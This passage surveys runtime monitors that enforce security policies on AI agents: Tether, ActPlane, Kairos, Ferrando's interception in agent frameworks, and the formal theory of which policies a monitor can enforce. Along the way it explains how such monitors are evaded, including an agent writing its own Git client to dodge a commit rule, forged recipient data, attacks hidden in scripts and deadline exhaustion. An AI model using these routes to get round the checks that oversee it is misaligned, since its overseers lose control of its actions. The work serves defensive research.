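| writes to a file, having read no other file | write |
| overwrites a file, having read one other file | copy |
| overwrites a file, having read several | concatenate |
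| prints output, having read files | read, once for each file |
| sends data over the network, having read files | uploadNet, once for each file |
| sends data over the network, having read none | sendNet |

There are eleven actions, and they determine how Tether updates its security labels. Let σ(f) be the label on the contents of file f, and T the label on the agent's context. As before, ⊔ combines two labels. When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f). When a command copies f to g, the new label on g is σ(f) combined with the label on g's folder, and T doesn't change.

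Suppose the office agent sorts the sales file into `summary.txt` with a command that prints nothing. Tether infers a copy, so `summary.txt` inherits the sales file's label but the agent's context does not. The agent can still email Dana about Friday's meeting. But in the original run, the agent had already read all 412 rows, so its context would also carry the label.

This vocabulary also keeps the rules short. Dogwood, the AWS policy language, works from a history of events and attaches no labels to files. To catch a confidential file that an agent copied under another name before uploading it, a Dogwood rule has to describe that sequence. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m kinds of copying action and up to k copies in a row, the policy needs

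m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three kinds and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a fifth copy would escape them all. A single broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the confidential one, but it would also block harmless files. Tether passes the label along at each copy, so one rule covers any number of copies.

The Lean proofs cover sequences of these eleven actions, but they don't establish that Tether infers the right actions from system calls. To test that step, the researchers generated sequences of file operations for which they knew the correct actions. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as a chain of shell commands or a direct transfer inside the kernel, and let Tether infer the actions. They then compared its decisions and final labels with those for the correct sequence. These tests can expose mistakes,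 but they can't rule out mistakes on methods the researchers didn't think to include.

The simplest approach is to classify tools by words in their names, as Kekatos and colleagues did. Their software's classification exactly matched their hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version looked for the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", and mistook Slack tools for approvals. It also misclassified tools that only look things up. Correcting these mistakes raised the share of successful attacks flagged on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. Across four versions of the classification, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%, although the rules stayed the same.

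Improving a monitor's logic can't correct errors in the events it receives. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same set of attacks through four monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm. All four flagged the same 347 attacks. The programs received the same stream of events, so their agreement is evidence that they applied the rule correctly, but not that the events described the attacks correctly.

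### Turning written rules into checks

The policy needs translation too, because people write rules for other people or for language models, and both can fill in what the words leave out. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files for programming agents in 64 popular software projects. Of 2,116 statements in these files, 1,361 were rules about what an agent should or shouldn't do. The researchers sorted the rules by what a monitor would need in order to check them.

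| What the monitor would need | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| an understanding of reasoning or style | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |
| the contents of files | 38% | prefer one way of declaring a variable |
| a single operation | 29% | never push to the main branch |
| several operations and their order | 16% | run the tests before committing |

Most rules also depend on facts about the project or the current task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Excluding rules about reasoning and style, only 26.4% of the rules specified everything a monitor would need. Among rules that involve several operations, 95% depended on the project or the task.

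Zheng and colleagues therefore have a language model read the project and write a concrete version of each rule. Their system, ActPlane, compiles it into checks that run in the operating system's kernel. For a project written in Python, the rule about tests might become:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

This rule ends any `git commit` the agent starts, unless the test program `pytest` has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. AGENT is a label on the agent's process. Every process the agent starts inherits the label, so the rule also applies to commits made by scripts the agent runs.

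A language model wrote rules that compiled for all 607 policies in the last two rows of the table, needing a second attempt for only two. But a rule that compiles can still misstate the policy. The researchers tested 38 of the policies on 190 short runs, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three monitors that watched tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 compliant runs, 17 of them because the translated rule was too broad.

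After the language model revised the rules using evidence from the 28 violating runs that ActPlane had handled wrongly, ActPlane handled 26 of those runs correctly. Because the same runs had prompted the revisions, the result doesn't show how well the new rules would work on other runs.

Even an accurate rule about `git commit` covers only that command, but the project's policy is meant to control changes to its code history. An agent could write its own Git client and make a commit without triggering the rule, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The client's file writes would still be visible at the kernel level, and a rule against all writes to the folder that holds the history would block them. But that rule would also block ordinary commands such as `git add`, which write to the same folder.

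Translation can also lose an important word. In the *VIGIL* tests, one specification restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated it left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving one appointment. Translation errors can make a monitor miss violations too. If the office's rule about "customer data" became a rule about files in the sales folder, it wouldn't cover customer data kept anywhere else.

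Writing the policy by hand doesn't remove the problem. Sistla and colleagues developed their policy with help from a language model, repeatedly testing it on benchmark runs and revising it until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. Their 4.7% false-positive rate may therefore underestimate the rate on tasks not used to develop the policy.

Even the number of false positives depends on how one reads the policy. In 50 of Tether's 74 false positives, the agent had edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, without being asked to. It made some of these edits while installing software. The benchmark counts these runs as harmless, but Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag them. Whether permission to install a program includes permission to edit the list of accounts depends on the user's request, and can't be determined from system calls.

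The researchers also gave their policy to Claude Code's language-model monitor as written instructions. The monitor's false-positive rate fell from 9.7% to 3.5%, lower than Tether's, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 91.6% to 89.2%. It could interpret the policy's words in light of the task, but with or without the policy, it didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

### Runs that Tether cannot model

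Tether caught all 344 attacks in its main test. In those runs, every action happened in the foreground and Tether had a definition for it. In harmless runs of that kind, its false-positive rate was 2.3% on the MonitoringBenchHonest benchmark and 5.0% on the LinuxArena benchmark. If the 344 attacks were a random sample of the attacks Tether can model, its true miss rate would probably be below 0.9%. But the benchmarks also contain many runs that Tether can't model.

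| | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| runs that require a judgement about content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| further runs that use background programs or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

Sistla and colleagues don't give the total number of runs, and don't make clear whether these are percentages of all the runs they could replay or only of those left out of the main test. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, the main test covered at most 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena, and the perfect detection rate would apply only to those runs.

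In the second row's runs, Tether can still detect that a command starts a background program or connects to a database, and block it or ask the user. But it can't distinguish a harmless query from one that retrieves every customer's address, and agents in LinuxArena often have good reason to use a database because they work on live software services. The 71.5% is the share of runs Tether could interrupt, not the share it could judge correctly.

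### Which policies can be decided from structured events

But a better definition of database queries wouldn't help with the runs in the first row. Kekatos and colleagues divide policies into four classes, which help explain why.

| Class | Example | What the events must contain |
|---|---|---|
| action-local | never delete a file | the current action and its arguments |
| relational | pay only people the account has dealt with before | values from earlier events |
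| metric | export data only within 24 hours of consent | the times of events |
| content-semantic | do not give unsafe medical advice | the meaning of free text |

A monitor that works from structured events can decide policies in the first three classes if the events contain the necessary facts. Kekatos and colleagues used benchmarks that often lacked these facts. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a device or setting. The rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a collection of attacks whose steps are individually harmless. On AgentDojo, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

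The rules were written to take earlier events into account, but AgentDojo records no approvals, so they judged each action alone and flagged every one of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is part of the agent's job.

A relational policy did better by flagging a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule on payments, it reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's published data, however, switching to the relational policy removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

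The policy relied on an event that means "this recipient is known", and an attacker could forge the evidence for it. The researchers added one line, formatted like account data, that named the attacker as an earlier recipient. The monitor then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They then redefined a known recipient as one whose name came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. The added line no longer worked, and the monitor flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still defeat this check.

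The benchmarks contain no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tested metric policies only on short logs that they wrote themselves. A monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent but flagged the same export at 48 hours. These tests show that the policy language can express time limits, but not how well those limits work in practice.

A monitor cannot check content-semantic policies even if the record has every structured field. Suppose the company forbids misleading statements to its accountant, Dana. The agent writes her two emails with the same recipient, length, time and sensitivity label. One accurately reports that sales fell, and the other claims that they rose. If the events contain only those fields, the emails are identical under the same-trace test. Including the full text distinguishes them, but a rule about fields and their order still cannot determine which statement is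 misleading.

About 29% of the STAC attacks fall outside structural rules for this reason. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records where many of the dangers are in the text, such as unsafe advice or misinformation. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two.

Approval is often given in free text as well. In 52.5% of tau-bench's recorded runs, customers give explicit permission before the agent changes anything, but none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. Customers write something like "yes, go ahead", and somebody has to judge what that covers.

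A company can have a language model read the text and add events such as "misleading" or "approved". A formal monitor then applies its rules to those events. Sistla and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which a trusted classifier predicts the actions. They note that any guarantee would then hold only if the classifier is correct.

### When labels may be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will make mistakes in a long run. Suppose a run has 200 events, and the classifier labels each correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability of at least one wrong label is

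1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The monitor's record therefore contains at least one wrong label in about 87% of runs. To have a 95% chance of getting all 200 labels right, the classifier could mislabel only about one event in 3,900.

Many of these mistakes don't affect the decision. Schneider's rule, for example, forbids any Send after a FileRead. If a run of 200 events breaks the rule with exactly one of each, the monitor can miss the violation only if the classifier mislabels at least one of those two events, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Mistakes in the other 198 labels can't hide the violation, though they can cause false alarms. If a harmless run has one FileRead followed by 199 other events, and one mistake in ten turns a harmless event into a Send, the monitor has about an 18% chance of wrongly stopping the run.

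Independence is a strong assumption, because mistakes often have a common cause. A classifier that doesn't recognise one way of uploading a file will probably miss it every time. If a 1% error rate came from 1% of runs in which every label was wrong, the other 99% of runs would have perfect records. Whether or not mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. For 200 events with an error rate of 1%, that sum is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With an error rate of 0.01%, the sum is 0.02, so at least 98% of runs will have a correct record.

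A monitor can also use the uncertainty instead of treating each label as certain. Sistla and colleagues propose extending Tether in this direction, and cite *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* as work on the problem. The arithmetic is simple for Schneider's two-state machine. Let p be the probability that the agent has already read a file, and r the probability that the next event is a FileRead. If the two are independent, the new value of p after that event is

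p + (1 − p)r.

Suppose the office agent has run two scripts, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.3 that the first read a file and 0.2 that the second did. Then p, the probability that at least one of them read a file, is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The agent now proposes a command that has a 0.9 probability of sending something out. The probability of a violation is 0.44 × 0.9, or about 40%, which the monitor can compare with the company's limit.

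If the probabilities might depend on each other, the monitor can calculate a range instead. The chance that at least one script read a file is at least 0.3 (if the second reads a file only when the first does) and at most 0.5 (if they never both do). The chance of a violation is then between 20% and 50%. A monitor that compares the upper figure with its limit doesn't need to assume independence, but it will block more harmless actions.

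A limit on the risk of each action doesn't by itself keep a whole run safe. If the monitor allows 200 actions that each have a 0.1% chance of violating the policy, those chances add up to 20%. The company could instead give each run a risk budget of, say, 5%. The monitor would add up the estimated risks of the actions it allowed and block any action that would take the total over the budget. In this example, it would allow only 50 actions. The probability of any violation in the run would then be at most 5%, provided that no estimate was lower than the action's true risk given everything that had happened before it.

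This condition is hard to meet when someone is trying to deceive the classifier. The company can measure error rates on ordinary emails, but an attacker can look for wording that the classifier misclassifies. If the classifier gives a hostile email a very low probability of being harmful, the monitor will add almost nothing to its running total and allow the email. The calculation limits the harm only from uncertainty that the classifier reports, so the company also needs to test the classifier against attackers.

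## Whether the monitor can stop what it sees

Even a classifier that labels every email correctly can't prevent a leak if the monitor detects the email only after the mail server has accepted it. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to be able to block an event as well as recognise it, and some events, such as the passing of a minute, can't be blocked.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends Schneider's theory by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by stopping the program, and *only observable* ones, which it can detect but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and for most monitors so is an administrator's decision to give somebody a new permission. A monitor can still take that decision into account when it evaluates later actions.

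### Two rules about time

Basin and colleagues work through two rules for a system with five events: fail, login, request, deliver and tick. Each tick marks one unit of time. The monitor can only observe ticks and failures, but it can prevent the other three events.

- The login rule: after a fail, there must be no login for at least 3 time units.
- The delivery rule: a deliver must follow every request within 3 time units.

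A failure can happen just before a tick, and then the next three ticks cover little more than two time units. The login rule therefore forbids a login until four ticks have passed. Likewise, a run breaks the delivery rule only at the fourth tick without a delivery.

| Trace so far | Next event | Does it break the rule? | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail, tick, tick | login | yes | yes |
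| fail, tick, tick, tick, tick | login | no | no need |
| request, tick, tick, tick | deliver | no | no need |
| request, tick, tick, tick | tick | yes | no |

A monitor can enforce the login rule with a counter, without ever having to prevent a failure or a tick. It sets the counter to 4 at every failure, subtracts 1 at every tick until the counter reaches 0, and refuses logins while the counter is above 0.

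No monitor can enforce the delivery rule exactly. When three ticks have followed a request without a delivery, the delivery may still come in time, so a transparent monitor has to allow the trace. The next event may be a fourth tick, which breaks the rule and which the monitor can't refuse. Stopping the program after the third tick doesn't help, because the clock keeps running and the program can no longer deliver.

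Both rules are safety properties in the usual sense. What separates them is the event that completes the violation, which is a login in one case and a tick in the other. Basin and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce a policy if and only if

1. every possible trace that violates the policy has a finite opening stretch that doesn't end in an only observable event and that no continuation can make acceptable;
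2. a computer can always decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some acceptable one;
3. the empty trace is acceptable.

The delivery rule fails condition 1 because a tick can make a violation irreversible. In the trace request tick⁴, a delivery could still prevent the violation at any point before the fourth tick, but not after it.

A maximum waiting time for a resource, one of Schneider's examples, fails the same condition. If the limit is 30 seconds and the monitor stops the system at second 30, the person waiting still has no access at second 31.

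An engineer can check for this problem directly if the rule is written as a simple automaton with one current state, like the office's rule on sending after reading. The engineer looks for a state that the system can reach through permitted events and in which an event the monitor can observe but not prevent would break the rule. The automaton for the delivery rule reaches such a state after a request and three ticks. The check is harder for automata that can have several current states at once. Basin and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. If the automaton also has an unlimited stack for remembering earlier events, no procedure can always give the answer.

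Both rules have counterparts in the office. If the customer database rejects the agent's password and the company wants the agent to wait three minutes before trying again, a monitor that intercepts login attempts can enforce the wait. If the company also wants the agent to answer every employee within three minutes, the monitor can block whatever the agent tries to do instead, but blocking doesn't make a language model write a reply.

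The same thing happens without any deadline. Suppose the monitor can observe another program copying the shared folder to an outside firm but can't prevent it. The company's rule is that the folder must not contain customer data when it is copied. If the agent saves `summary.txt` there, it hasn't broken the rule yet, since it might remove the file in time. But if the copying comes first, the monitor can only report the leak. The company can enforce a stricter rule that forbids saving customer data in the folder at all, because the monitor can prevent the saving. But this stricter rule also stops an agent that would have removed the file in time.

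### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor could enforce the delivery rule if it could make the delivery itself. In the office, it could send the employee a standard message after the third tick, saying that a colleague will take over. This satisfies the rule only if the company counts such a message as an answer. *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) studies monitors of this kind, which can cause some actions and suppress others in real time, and points out that these abilities determine which policies a monitor can enforce.

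*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more than safety properties. The paper models this monitor as an *edit automaton*. Based on its current state and the program's next requested action, the automaton moves to a new state and either carries out any action while the request waits, or removes the request without carrying it out. It can allow an action by carrying out the same action and then removing the request, and it can stop the program by removing every later request.

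An edit automaton can enforce more rules than a monitor that can only allow or block actions, because it can report that an action has succeeded, hold it back, and carry it out later if the run turns out to be acceptable. For example, a monitor that can only allow or block can't exactly enforce the rule that the office agent must delete every temporary copy of customer data. Suppose the agent writes such a copy to `summary.txt`, emails a colleague and then deletes the file. An edit automaton holds back the write, and also the email, because it has to keep the actions in order. When the agent requests the deletion, the automaton carries out all three actions. If the agent stops before then, the automaton carries out neither the write nor the email, so no copy is left behind.

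Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for every *renewal property* that accepts the empty run and for which a computer can check any finite run. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable if and only if infinitely many of its opening stretches are. The monitor can then wait for the next acceptable stretch and release everything up to that point. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the rule about temporary copies isn't quite one. Suppose an agent that runs forever always writes a new copy before deleting the old one:

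write 1, write 2, delete 1, write 3, delete 2, write 4, …

Suppose an agent must eventually delete every copy it makes, and the monitor holds back the agent's actions until no copies would remain. If the agent always makes a new copy before deleting the previous one, every copy is eventually deleted, so the run is acceptable. But at least one copy exists at all times after the first step, so the monitor would hold back everything forever. This problem doesn't arise if the agent may have only one copy at a time.

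The theory also assumes the monitor can pretend to carry out any action, which Ligatti et al. acknowledge is often false. If the agent in the example needs the colleague's answer before it can continue, the monitor can't pretend to have sent the email, because only the colleague can write the answer. A time-dependent action may have a different effect if the monitor releases it later. The monitor also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

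Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions by both abilities.

| | The monitor can cause it | The monitor can't cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can prevent it | opening a file | sending an email |
| The monitor can't prevent it | an extra delay before a request | a clock tick |

When Khoury and Hallé say that a monitor can suppress an email, they mean that it can refuse to send it. Ligatti and colleagues use email as their example of an action that a monitor can't suppress, but they mean that the monitor can't pretend to have sent an email and decide about it afterwards. Refusing is enough to enforce a safety property. To enforce a rule that a run may break for a while and then satisfy again, the monitor must be able to hold back the actions in between and carry them out later.

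Khoury and Hallé also prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of policies it can enforce. If the monitor can only observe events, the only policy it can enforce is the one that permits everything.

### Deciding just before an action becomes irreversible

*Kairos*, released in October 2026, describes a monitor that holds back an AI agent's actions in this way. In its example, a programming agent follows a setup guide from the web that includes installing a *commit hook*, a script that runs whenever somebody records a change to the project. Legitimate guides often include hooks, so blocking them all would stop a lot of ordinary work. But a malicious hook could steal passwords, and the monitor can't distinguish it from a legitimate one by the installation alone.

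The monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer it. Here it defers the hook's installation, so the agent carries on as though the hook were installed, while the real project stays unchanged. When the agent records a change, the hook runs inside the agent's virtual machine and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The monitor refuses that request and, because of it, also discards the hook.

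How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the agent needs from it.

| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent sees in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| changing or deleting a file in the working folder | makes the change in a separate layer over the folder | the folder as if the change had happened |
| a request that changes something on an outside server, when the agent needs only a confirmation | keeps the request at a network proxy | a stand-in reply |
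| a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page | decides before sending it | nothing until the decision |

The agent's next actions may depend on a held effect, so the monitor groups later effects with it and either carries out or discards the whole group. The monitor can restore the files but not the agent's memory. If it blocks an email after giving the agent a stand-in confirmation, it has to tell the agent that the email wasn't sent. Otherwise the agent might tell the employee that it was.

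The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. The monitor must decide on the current group when another effect needs holding or when the task ends, which may be before the revealing event happens.

Most effects never reach this stage. The monitor releases an effect immediately if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources and its destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses any effect the operator's rules forbid, and defers the rest to a person or, in the tests, to a separate language model. That model receives the user's task and the trace, including what happened after the deferral. It can't overrule the monitor's refusal, and the monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal.

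The tests used AgentDojo and two benchmarks derived from it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what it has to do as it works. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. Each cell gives the result without the monitor and then with it.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
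|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, then 2.7% | 82.7%, then 85.1% | 59.8%, then 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, then 1.7% | 53.3%, then 51.7% | 55.5%, then 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, then 8.8% | 66.7%, then 65.3% | not reported |

To find out what deferral contributed, the researchers also ran AgentDojo with a monitor that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. The share of successful attacks didn't change measurably, but when it wasn't under attack, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, half as many as with deferral. The simple rules therefore provided most of the security, and the option to defer kept the agent useful. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of asking a language model, because the strict monitor did neither.

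Holding an effect disrupts a task more when later steps depend on it, which explains why task completion fell under attack on AgentDyn. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their usual completion rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. On AutoDojo, the attacks that still succeeded involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The deciding model mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's own.

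The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, not counting time spent waiting for the language model to decide about a deferred effect. Those decisions increased token use by 17.7% without an attack and by 33.6% under attack.

The security results and the delays were measured in different set-ups. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. The adapter supplied the tool's name and arguments, and the policy listed which tools were reversible. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests, so it would have less information to judge by. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. None of the benchmarks includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, which are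 the attacks where waiting should help most.

Delaying an action helps only if the monitor can learn something useful in the meantime. If it can hold an email for the hour that the office's mail server takes to scan the attachment, it can use the result to decide whether to let the email through. But in the original run, the email to Dana was almost the agent's last action, and nothing that followed would have shown whether she needed the customers' names. Holding the email would have helped only by giving a person or another model a chance to read it.

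### What current agent software lets a monitor intercept

Whether an event is controllable depends on both the event and how the company has connected the monitor. Ferrando worked out which operations a monitor can hold in three common kinds of agent software: the framework LangGraph; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools; and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that one agent uses to give tasks to another.

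| Software | What the monitor can hold | What it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | the start of a workflow, explicit changes to its stored state, calls to wrapped tools | individual steps, the branch taken, model calls, retries, results |
| MCP | wrapped tool calls and reads of outside resources | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | outgoing messages, task requests, requests to cancel | status updates, finished work, failures |

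A monitor can stop the office agent from giving a job to another firm's agent. Once it has allowed the request, it can only read the progress reports and ask for the job to be cancelled, though the other agent may have acted by then. An event's name doesn't show whether the monitor can pause the action. The MCP software can send the monitor an event marked "before" and carry on without waiting, if somebody has configured it only to observe.

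Ferrando tested the held operations with seven scripted workflows in which an agent repairs a computer system and reports on it. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair, and another checked where each report was going and whether it contained a secret. All six unsafe requests took effect without monitors, two took effect with either monitor alone, and none took effect with both. The monitors blocked none of the 28 safe requests. No language model chose the actions, so the test shows that the software can stop a request in time but doesn't measure how often real agents would make unsafe ones.

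The workflows also continued after a refusal, so the monitor has to handle later requests correctly. A monitor might enter a permanent "violation" state when the agent attempts a forbidden email. If the company then blocks everything, the agent can't send even a harmless email, although the forbidden one was never sent. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is also risky, because it may erase an approval or a withdrawal of permission that later decisions need. Ferrando's solution is to judge each new request by the effects that took place and the evidence that still applies.

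### When no verdict arrives in time

Even a monitor that can hold an action may fail to reach a decision because it crashes, loses its connection or takes too long. In Ferrando's system, each monitor has a deadline, and a verdict that arrives after the final decision can't change it. A late verdict may still lead somebody to investigate or repair the damage.

The company therefore has to choose in advance whether the system fails open and permits the action when no verdict arrives, or fails closed and refuses it. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions in a run, and the monitor independently misses its deadline on 2% of them. A fail-closed system would refuse at least one action in about a third of harmless runs (1 − 0.98²⁰). A fail-open system would interrupt none of these runs but would leave one action in 50 unchecked. An attacker may be able to raise that share, for instance by attaching a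 file too long for the monitor to finish reading in time.

Ferrando's proof that a monitor prevents every violation applies only to fail-closed systems that check and carry out actions one at a time. Suppose the office allows twenty emails per run and the agent has sent nineteen. If the agent requests two more at once and the monitor checks both against the same count, it allows each as the twentieth, and the agent sends twenty-one.

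The delay a monitor adds depends mostly on how long it takes to respond. In Ferrando's measurements, a call to a wrapped tool took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 with eight, but these monitors responded immediately. A monitor that calls a language model needs a much longer deadline, and one that waits for a person may need hours.

Refusing an action isn't always safer than allowing it. If the agent is trying to withdraw an outsider's access to the shared folder, refusing leaves the folder open to that person. The company can set the default separately for each type of action, so that emailing an attachment has to wait for the monitor's verdict but withdrawing access doesn't. Rules with deadlines make the choice harder because checking takes time. If the agent has to answer employees within three minutes and the monitor takes four to check the answer, the monitor has caused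 the violation.
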